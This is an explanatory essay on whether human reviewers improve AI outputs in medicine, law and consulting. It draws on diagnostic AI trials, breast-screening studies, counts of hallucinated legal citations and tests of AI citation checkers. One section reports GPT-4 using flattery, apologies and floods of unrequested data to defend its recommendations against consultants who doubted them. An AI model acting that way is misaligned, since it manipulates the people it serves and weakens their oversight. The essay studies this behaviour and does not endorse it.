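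Google researchers tried changing the division of labor between AI and physician instead. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, g-AMIE, which interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. A second AI component screens each message and rewrites any that contains such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician reads the note and the transcript, makes any needed edits, and either authorizes the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

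Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted interviews under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians did not know who had written each note. Independent physicians rated the overall result higher with g-AMIE, and overseeing it took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

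The physicians' edits were less successful. They improved the diagnosis in 6.7 percent of g-AMIE's 60 scenarios and worsened it in 21.7 percent. Edits improved the diagnosis more often when a person had conducted the interview, in 20 percent of scenarios for the early-career physicians and about 17 percent for the other group. This is partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with and left less to correct. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study does not replicate existing practice and probably underestimates clinicians.

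The physicians also could not use the transcript to check for warning signs that g-AMIE had not asked about. Each scenario came with ten warning signs to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64 percent of them on average, compared with 40 and 52 percent for the two human groups. If g-AMIE never asked whether the patient had fainted, the transcript contained no answer, and the physician could only notice the missing question and arrange a follow-up.

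### What researchers have measured about lawyers

No comparable figure exists for lawyers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but court records do not show how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing. Lawyers could be catching 50 percent of fabricated citations or 99 percent.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates about one documented hallucination per 41,000 American cases. It points out that the total includes filings prepared without AI, so the figure does not show how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinations. Clio sells legal software, so it has an interest in a low number.

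Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT gives false legal citations. They gave eight versions the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o version in 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, so a lawyer has more to check and is less likely to recognize a false citation from memory.

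The hardest error to catch, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, is an invented quotation, attributed to a real case, that accurately reflects what the court said. Searching the opinion for the quoted words would expose it in seconds, but nothing about the quotation prompts a lawyer to check. Using a specialist legal product does not remove the problem. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*.

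Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the closest experiment to this question, which involved about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize a legal rule from five sources, and the other worked without AI. Both groups then wrote a memo applying the rule to new facts without AI, and had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini. The students who had used AI for the summary wrote better summaries and better unaided memos, so using AI had not stopped them from understanding the law. But the revision with Gemini made many memos slightly worse, particularly those of the strongest students.

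The students evidently accepted some changes that they should have rejected. Graders scored the finished memos, so the results don't show how many bad suggestions the students received or caught. To measure that, researchers could give practicing lawyers AI-written memos with known faults (an invented case, a misused one and a missing precedent) and count how many of each the lawyers find before a realistic deadline.

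### Consultants who argued with the model

A reviewer who doubts an AI's answer may ask the AI whether it is sure. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a Harvard working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines how the AI responds. Walsh summarizes the paper in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The researchers studied 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

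When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and arguments to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept its conclusion. If they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 sometimes supplied large amounts of data that nobody had requested, which could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgment.

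The study shows that asking the same model to justify itself is a poor check, because a consultant can get a fluent defense of either a good or a bad recommendation. But co-author Hila Lifshitz's claim to Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised" goes too far. The study covers one older model on one business case, and it counts persuasive replies, not how often those replies led consultants to accept a wrong answer. Defending an answer is also the right response when the answer is correct.

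In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed real patients' records with and without a version of Google's AMIE. In one case, AMIE reported a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging report. When the cardiologist asked about it directly, AMIE withdrew the claim.

The cardiologist could check AMIE's claim against the report, but the consultants had no document showing which brand would succeed. An answer that a model changes after an objection is no more reliable than one it keeps, because a model that changes its answer whenever a user objects will also change correct answers. The consultants' best option was to check the facts outside the chat, as Randazzo's team recommends.

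### What helps a reviewer catch an error

A reviewer who has already formed an opinion can at least notice when the AI disagrees. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) therefore proposes that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and send disagreements to a second clinician.

Their worked example also suggests an upper limit on the catch rate. In 1,000 hypothetical cases, the AI is wrong in 75, and an unaided doctor is also wrong in 15 of those. A doctor who kept every first diagnosis would be right in the other 60, or 80 percent of the AI's errors. The doctor could exceed 80 percent only if seeing the AI's answer helped in some of the remaining 15. A hospital could estimate this limit before buying the system by measuring how often doctors and the AI are wrong in the same cases.

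The AI should form its opinion independently too, because it may repeat a diagnosis that a doctor shares when asking for a second opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). When the AI answered after the clinician, its diagnoses included all of the clinician's in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it answered first.

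Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects experts from its errors. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates at least two weeks before they saw the AI's, but the AI's estimates influenced their final answers almost as much as their own did. All the physicians in Liu and Wu's trial recorded a diagnosis first, but their final accuracy ranged from about 50 to 72 percent.

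Time pressure also affects how experts use AI advice. The pathology experts did half of the assessments under a time limit, which made them rely more on the AI. They did not change right answers to wrong ones more often, but when they did, the wrong answers were further from the truth. In law, the researchers who ran the Minnesota experiment advise against using AI under tight deadlines or when tired, although this is when professionals are most tempted to use it. Liu and colleagues note that lawyers often blame lack of time for unchecked citations.

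Reviewers do best when they have something to compare the output with. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Doctors checking their own dictation know what the note should say. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

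Experts can overlook omissions in AI advice even when they have the full record. Cardiologists in O'Sullivan's study reported that AMIE had missed nothing in 93.5 percent of cases. Specialists who later read the assessments written with AMIE's help found important content missing from 17.8 percent of them. AMIE still helped overall, since 37.4 percent of the assessments by cardiologists working alone were missing important content.

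Finally, it helps experts to know how often the tool fails, and on what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias, and notes that early experience strongly shapes how people use a system later. If a tool's first forty recommendations are all good, a doctor may conclude that it can be trusted, although a tool that errs in 5 percent of cases has about a 13 percent chance of getting the first forty right. Hospitals could counter this overconfidence by including known AI errors in doctors' training and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. Law firms could do the same with incorrect citations, but a consultancy would first have to establish which strategic recommendations were wrong.

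## Whether a human reviewer still improves the result when the AI is more accurate

A reviewer who improves the results of a weak AI system can worsen those of a strong one, because the strong system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the reviewer might change by mistake.

### When review raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. The reviewer leaves a share 1 − *w* of the right answers alone and repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones, so accuracy after review is

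*a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

This is higher than *a* only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*,

which is the earlier condition written with accuracy instead of the error rate.

Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a doctor corrects half of its 50 errors. If the doctor also wrongly overrides 2 percent of the right answers, the review corrects 25 cases and spoils 19, so accuracy rises from 95 to 95.6 percent. If the doctor wrongly overrides 5 percent of them, accuracy falls to 92.75 percent. With an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, the same doctor would improve accuracy only by overriding fewer than about one in 200 right answers.

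The table gives the wrongful override rate at which review stops helping.

| AI accuracy | Catch rate 30% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The doctor's own accuracy does not appear in the formula, but it matters if the doctor cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If this doctor always replaces the AI's answer, *c* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.2, and accuracy falls from the AI's 95 percent to 80 percent. If the doctor always accepts the AI's answer, both rates are zero and accuracy stays at 95 percent. The doctor improves on the AI only by overriding it mostly when it is wrong.

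A reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI can sometimes still improve the result. For example, a pharmacist who could not have made the diagnosis may know that the patient is allergic to the recommended drug.

The catch rate will probably fall as AI systems improve, because developers are likely to fix the obvious errors first, and the remaining errors will be harder for a doctor to see. A hospital that measured a catch rate of 50 percent with last year's system shouldn't assume that it still holds.

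### When some errors matter more than others

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. To allow for severity, let *G* be the average harm that the reviewer prevents by repairing a wrong answer, and *H* the average harm from spoiling a right one. Review is then worth having, leaving aside its cost, if

(1 − *a*) × *c* × *G* > *a* × *w* × *H*.

In the example where accuracy fell to 92.75 percent, the doctor corrected 25 wrong answers and made 47 or 48 right answers wrong. Review would still reduce total harm if the errors the doctor corrected were, on average, at least 1.9 times as harmful as the errors the doctor introduced.

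That could easily happen in an emergency department. Suppose the AI decides which of 1,000 patients with chest pain can go home, and its 50 errors include sending home five patients who are having a heart attack. The doctor corrects 25 of the errors, including four of those five, but also wrongly overrides 47 or 48 correct decisions, each time keeping a healthy person in the hospital overnight. Overall accuracy is lower, but four more people get treatment for a heart attack, and most hospitals would accept the unnecessary stays in exchange.

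The weighting can also count against the reviewer. If the doctor sends home two patients whom the AI had rightly admitted with heart attacks, half of the benefit is lost. So anyone who defends review because it prevents disasters also has to count the disasters it causes.

### MAI-DxO and its human competitors

The comparison with the widest gap between AI and doctors comes from Microsoft. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that works through a case step by step. Its developers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis.

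One language model, the "gatekeeper", has the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that is not in the published case, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test would not help. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and found none that revealed the diagnosis. Another model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same treatment.

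MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays five roles. It ranks the possible diseases, chooses tests, argues against the leading diagnosis, objects to expensive tests of little value, and checks its own consistency. In the preprint, MAI-DxO using OpenAI's o3 was right in about 80 percent of cases, at an average cost of $2,397 per case for visits and tests. Without the five roles, o3 was nearly as accurate (78.6 percent), but the average cost was $7,850, so the roles mainly saved money. The doctors were right in 20 percent of cases, at an average cost of $2,963.

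Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test of Microsoft's MAI-DxO was artificial and denied doctors the textbooks and other aids they would normally use. The peer-reviewed version of the study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, partly answers this. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22 percent without textbooks and online references and 36 percent with them, while MAI-DxO scored 83 percent. Access to references therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

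The physicians were generalists working alone. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that specialists might work together on a case this hard. A generalist would usually refer such a patient to somebody else, so the 36 percent is weak evidence of how often a good hospital would reach the right diagnosis. The simulation also could not measure what happens to patients. Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital use MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that this work will begin with sorting patients in emergency waiting rooms.

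Most importantly, these scores compare doctors' answers with the AI's. They don't show whether doctors reviewing the AI's answers would do better than the AI alone. The formula gives some idea of how hard a reviewer's job would be. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17 percent of the complex cases. If a generalist could correct one in ten of those errors, review would help only if the generalist wrongly changed no more than about 2 percent of the right answers. That would take great restraint from someone who usually misdiagnoses such cases. A doctor has more to contribute on the emergency cases. If the doctor caught 30 percent of the AI's errors, they could wrongly override up to 7.5 percent of its right answers before review did harm.

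A study of real emergency patients found a smaller gap. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model at several points between patients' arrival and hospital admission (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). In early cases, the model gave the right or a very close diagnosis about 67 percent of the time, compared with roughly 50 to 55 percent for physicians (Science's *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*). The records came from 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research, so the 12-point difference between 67 and 55 percent amounts to about nine patients. The model, o1-preview, dates from 2024, so the gap may be wider with current systems.

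### What happens when doctors and AI work together

Access to a more accurate AI barely improved physicians' diagnoses in a randomized trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, and those who could not scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

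One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot well. Everett and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier trial, tested this with the same cases and scoring. They instructed GPT-4 to list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's and to criticize each diagnosis. In their trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to give their own answers before seeing it.

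| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

So the doctors gained 7 to 10 points from the AI, instead of 2. Everett and colleagues credit the new instructions, since GPT-4 alone performed about equally well in both trials. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may have come from practice, since 32 percent of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one.

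The doctors still did no better than the AI alone. The AI scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its score came from only 30 responses to six cases, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction. The scoring may also have underrated the AI, because it suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

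The 43 doctors who answered first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's analysis, and lower in 12. These figures measure how well the AI reviews doctors' answers. To test doctors as reviewers, researchers have to start with the AI's answers and count how many the doctors improve or make worse.

In Google's g-AMIE study, physicians' edits worsened the AI's proposed diagnosis about three times as often as they improved it. The physicians may still have helped in other ways, for instance by correcting the treatment plan or preventing a rare but dangerous mistake.

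Broader research has found similar results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination beat either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did significantly worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

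Most current systems are newer than these experiments and more accurate than the systems tested in them, so more tasks now fall into the second group. But the pooled result is an average over many tasks and ways of working together, so it does not show whether a particular hospital's radiologists improve on its software.

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew a stronger conclusion in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay. They expect that once AI is consistently better than doctors, doctors who correct it will worsen its results, for two reasons. People, especially highly trained experts, tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that these are more accurate, which raises *w* in the formula. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skill, which lowers *c*. The four also think autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of them have financial interests in medical AI companies,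 as Medical Economics discloses.

Their comparison with chess supports a more cautious conclusion. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, but computers alone did not surpass the best teams of people and computers until 2017. For years, players who would have lost to the computer could still improve its play. The strongest of those players had a lot of practice at deciding when to trust the computer, and they found out within hours whether they were right, while doctors often wait months to find out and may never do so.

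Most of the evidence behind the essay also comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. One exception is a 2023 randomized trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of an AI voice assistant. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin dosing suits a machine well because blood sugar readings soon show whether the last adjustment was right.

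### Breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence than any of these comparisons, because researchers tested AI on a whole screening program and then tracked who developed cancer. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

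About 90 percent of mammograms in the AI group went to only one reader each (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*), which cut the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. The radiologists still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

The main test was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the screening is better, because some of the additional ones might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive, and many were missed at screening. They also provide a reference standard that doesn't depend on whether readers agree with each other.

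Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. The totals were 82 and 93 (Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

The 12 percent difference could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. But the researchers had decided in advance to count the AI group as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they narrowly did. Screening with AI detected a larger share of all cancers (80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent) and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5 percent). Nobody yet knows whether screening with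 AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, which the trial did not measure.

These results are strong evidence that AI can take over part of the checking, but they don't show that it can do without people, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI without a radiologist. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers and AI alone found 2 percent fewer, and both results met the study's standard for being no worse (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*). By that count, adding a radiologist to the AI increased the number of cancers found by about 6 percent, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure of this. They also leave out how many healthy women each arrangement would have called back.

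Breast screening also shows that average accuracy can mislead. About eight in 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. A program that called every mammogram normal would have been right for about 992 of 1,000 women. The actual screening was right for about 984, because it called back around 15 healthy women to find six or seven cancers. The unweighted formula would therefore rank the program above the actual screening, even though the program would find no cancers.

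### Choosing what people review

MASAI's design suggests that reviewers can stay useful as AI improves if they focus on the cases where they are most likely to help. Suppose the AI that is right in 950 of 1,000 cases can identify the 100 hardest, and that it is right in 891 of the 900 easy cases and 59 of the 100 hard ones. A doctor who corrects 50 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its right answers reviews only the hard cases. The doctor corrects about 20 errors and introduces about three, which raises the number of right answers to about 968. If the same doctor reviews all 1,000 cases, the number falls to about 928.

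The doctor is equally skilled in both arrangements. The result improves because the doctor doesn't review the easy cases, where they would have corrected four or five errors but changed about 45 right answers to wrong ones. But this also means nobody sees the nine errors the AI made with high confidence. If one of those could be fatal, the hospital might still want someone to check every case for that error.

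Hospitals can also reduce wrongful overrides by requiring a second doctor to confirm each override. Suppose the second doctor approves 80 percent of the good overrides and 20 percent of the bad ones. The catch rate falls from 50 to 40 percent, but the wrongful override rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, and accuracy after review is about 96 percent instead of 92.75. The second doctor reviews fewer than one case in ten, unless the first doctor often replaces one wrong answer with another. This works only if the second doctor judges each case independently instead of simply favoring a colleague's answer over the AI's.

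A third rule would let a reviewer override the AI only by naming information it did not have, such as a symptom missing from the record. Reviewers would then contribute what only they know and defer to the AI on the reasoning it does better. The rule would also block some good overrides, because an experienced doctor can sense that something is wrong before being able to say what. A doctor in that position could order another test instead of changing the diagnosis.

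### Loss of skill

All these calculations hold the reviewer's skill fixed, but people who rely on AI may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can point them out on the screen. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

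A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using it routinely for other patients. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, which suggests that the doctors had become less watchful or less skilled when they worked without AI.

The study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have been busier. Doctors might also have saved the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest even if no doctor had lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published more than a year later, bases its main findings on nine studies, and this is the only one about retained skill. It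 treats the result as a hypothesis that needs testing and concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such losses are.

Doctors who always have the software would find more adenomas than before, so the loss, even if real, would not by itself be a reason to stop using it. The loss matters when the software is unavailable, and when a doctor has to notice what it missed.

In that second situation, lost skill lowers the catch rate. In the earlier example, the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and the doctor catches half of its errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of its right answers. Per 1,000 cases, review corrects 25 wrong answers and spoils 19 right ones, a net gain of six. If the catch rate falls by a fifth, as adenoma detection did, to about 40 percent, the net gain drops to one. A decline that would be hard to notice in daily work therefore removes most of the benefit.

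Losing skill could raise or lower *w*. A doctor who has lost skill may change more right answers to wrong ones, or may also lose confidence and override the AI less often. In the second case average accuracy could rise, but the doctor would be less useful if the AI suddenly got worse. Suppose a faulty update lowers the AI's accuracy from 95 to 80 percent overnight, so that it makes 200 errors in every 1,000 cases. A doctor who catches half of the errors corrects 100, and one who catches 40 percent corrects 80. The hospital may not have noticed the lost skill before the update, because the AI was usually right.

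Regular practice without AI might preserve the skill, and would let a hospital measure it. An endoscopist could work without the software one day in ten. But patients examined on those days would be less likely to have their adenomas found, and they might reasonably object. Using recorded procedures with known findings would avoid this, but would leave out the skill of steering the camera.

Trainees are a different problem because they have no skill to lose yet. A radiologist who has always seen the software's marks first may never learn to find a faint tumor unaided. The hospital would then have fewer people each year who can catch the software's errors, but it would not see this as a decline because these radiologists have no earlier performance to compare with.

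### Lawyers as reviewers

In law, whether review helps depends heavily on what the lawyer is checking. A lawyer who looks up a citation in a case database does not have to be a better lawyer than the AI, because the search finds nearly all invented cases and almost never leads anyone to delete a real one. If 99 percent of the AI's citations are real, and the lawyer catches 95 percent of the false ones and wrongly deletes one real citation in 1,000, the share of sound citations rises from 99 to about 99.9 percent. This check remains worthwhile as the AI becomes more accurate, until false citations are so rare that the harm they cause no longer justifies the time spent looking for them.

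Questions of judgment, such as which of two arguments is stronger, are more like diagnosis. The commercial research tools in the 2025 study that Williams cites gave wrong or unsupported answers to at least 17 percent of queries. At that error rate, a lawyer who corrects half of the errors improves the overall result as long as they spoil fewer than one in ten of the right answers. A competent lawyer could probably manage that. If the tool were right 99 percent of the time, the lawyer would have to spoil fewer than one in 200, and a confident senior partner who often rewrites other people's work could easily exceed that limit.

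The Minnesota experiment with law students provides only indirect evidence on this question. The strongest students' work often got worse when they accepted the AI's revisions, and a good AI draft could similarly get worse when a weaker human editor revises it. The experiment found no loss of skill from using AI, but the students had used it for one task before working unaided, whereas the doctors in the colonoscopy study had used it routinely.

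To measure a lawyer's value as a reviewer, researchers would need to include both sound and faulty AI memos, because a lawyer who objected to everything would score well on a test with only faulty ones. Graders could compare each memo before and after review, without knowing which version was which, and count the arguments the lawyer had fixed and those the lawyer had made worse. A law firm could run this test with its own lawyers and software, and might find that some partners should check the citations but not change the arguments.

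## Whether AI checkers find the errors that people miss

AI checkers have found errors that people missed. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53, all of which had passed peer review. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made diagnoses alone and then read an AI's suggestions. Each corrected between 35.4 and 47.2 percent of their wrong diagnoses. They also changed some right diagnoses to wrong ones, but all five improved overall.

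An AI checker's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises and whether it makes the same mistakes as the system or person it checks.

### A test of citation checkers

Liu and colleagues, who counted fabricated citations in court filings, also built a test for software that looks for them. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half. They added 300 statements that older LLMs had generated about what a case had decided, of which 258 were wrong.

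GPT-5 ran as an agent that could look up citations in CourtListener (a free database of American court opinions), search the web and read the opinions it found. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.8 with similar tools. The table shows what share of each type of error the two agents found in the 390 test items.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
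| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The case is right but the page is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation differs from the original | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The share of errors that a checker flags is its *recall*. The share of its flags that point to real errors is its *precision*. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4 percent but a precision of only 40.8 percent, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. The *F1 score* combines the two measures:

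F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-5's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0 percent. Claude Code found fewer of the errors (62.8 percent) but raised far fewer false alarms (76.1 percent of its flags were correct), so its F1 score was higher, at 68.8 percent. Without search tools, GPT-5 found 58.2 percent of the errors.

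GPT-5 also found more than ten previously unnoticed mistakes that Liu and colleagues had not planted. The lawyers who wrote the briefs had misspelled case names or given the wrong volume number.

The 83.2 percent for unsupported claims probably overstates how well GPT-5 would do on a current brief. Most of the errors in that category came from the older LLMs, which often got a case badly wrong, and a newer model's errors may be subtler. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5 percent of them. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

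### What false alarms cost a court

About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, far more than a court would normally see. The results imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged roughly 40 of every 100 correct citations, and Claude Code roughly six.

Suppose a court receives briefs with 1,000 citations, ten of them wrong, and a law clerk needs ten minutes to check a citation. If the rates from the test carried over, GPT-5 would find eight of the errors and raise about 400 false alarms, and the clerk would need about 68 hours to check all its flags. Claude Code would find six and raise about 60 false alarms, and checking its flags would take about 11 hours. Checking every citation by hand would take 167 hours. Claude Code's precision would fall from 76 percent in the test to about 9 percent, only because errors are rarer in these briefs.

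Which tool is better depends on the user's needs, which the F1 score does not take into account. A lawyer checking a draft before filing might prefer GPT-5, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error could lead to a sanction. A judge deciding whom to question about fabricated cases would want fewer false accusations.

Checkers raise some false alarms because they cannot access the source. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find, many of them to decisions with only a Westlaw or Lexis number. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of these as errors, GPT-5 33 and Claude Code 14. Liu and colleagues point out that Canada has a free public database with nearly complete coverage of recent judgments, so checking whether a case exists is much easier there.

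A checker can reduce this problem by labeling a citation undecided when it cannot verify it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) ran automatic checks on 40,840 citations written by LLMs, most of them academic. The checks left 35.4 percent undecided, including any legal citation that CourtListener could not match. A person would have to look up those citations by hand.

ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. *HALLMARK* notes that the organizers reported a significant rate of false positives, so it was essential to confirm each hallucination before rejecting a paper.

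### Real cases cited for the wrong point

AI checkers miss some citation errors even when they have the text of the cited source. *Is this Citation on Point?* gave 14 model configurations that text and asked whether it supported the claim. When the researcher replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93 to 100 percent of the time. When only the page number was wrong, they detected it 37 to 61 percent of the time in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent of the time in briefs.

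The models tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic, even if it did not support the claim. For example, they might accept a page about compensation for dismissed employees as support for a claim that a dismissed employee was entitled to notice.

Models that caught more of these errors often raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61 percent of the citations to wrong pages but flagged 35 percent of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 percent and flagged only 4 percent of the valid citations. Instructing the models to check for support on the cited page increased both correct detections and false alarms. Some of the supposed errors may have been harmless, because legal analysts who labeled a sample agreed with the intended answers only 84 to 88 percent of the time.

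### How often newer models invent citations

Progress has been uneven. In Liu and colleagues' test of ChatGPT versions, GPT-5.1 gave false citations about five times as often as the best 2024 version.

Results from late 2026 are better for the leading models. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked every statute section they cited from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none. Some open models still invented sections often, including GLM 5.3 Flash (14.9 percent) and a version of it with additional legal training (11.1 percent). Of the 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, which a simple lookup would expose.

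Models also do better when they can search for sources. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of zero in several settings when it answered legal questions using retrieved documents, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B reached 46.6 percent in one setting. Neither study tested citations to American case law, which is much larger than a national statute book and harder to search for free.

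If models stop inventing cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be citations of real cases that do not support the claim. Automatic checkers are worse at finding these errors than at finding invented cases.

### Debate and critique with human judges

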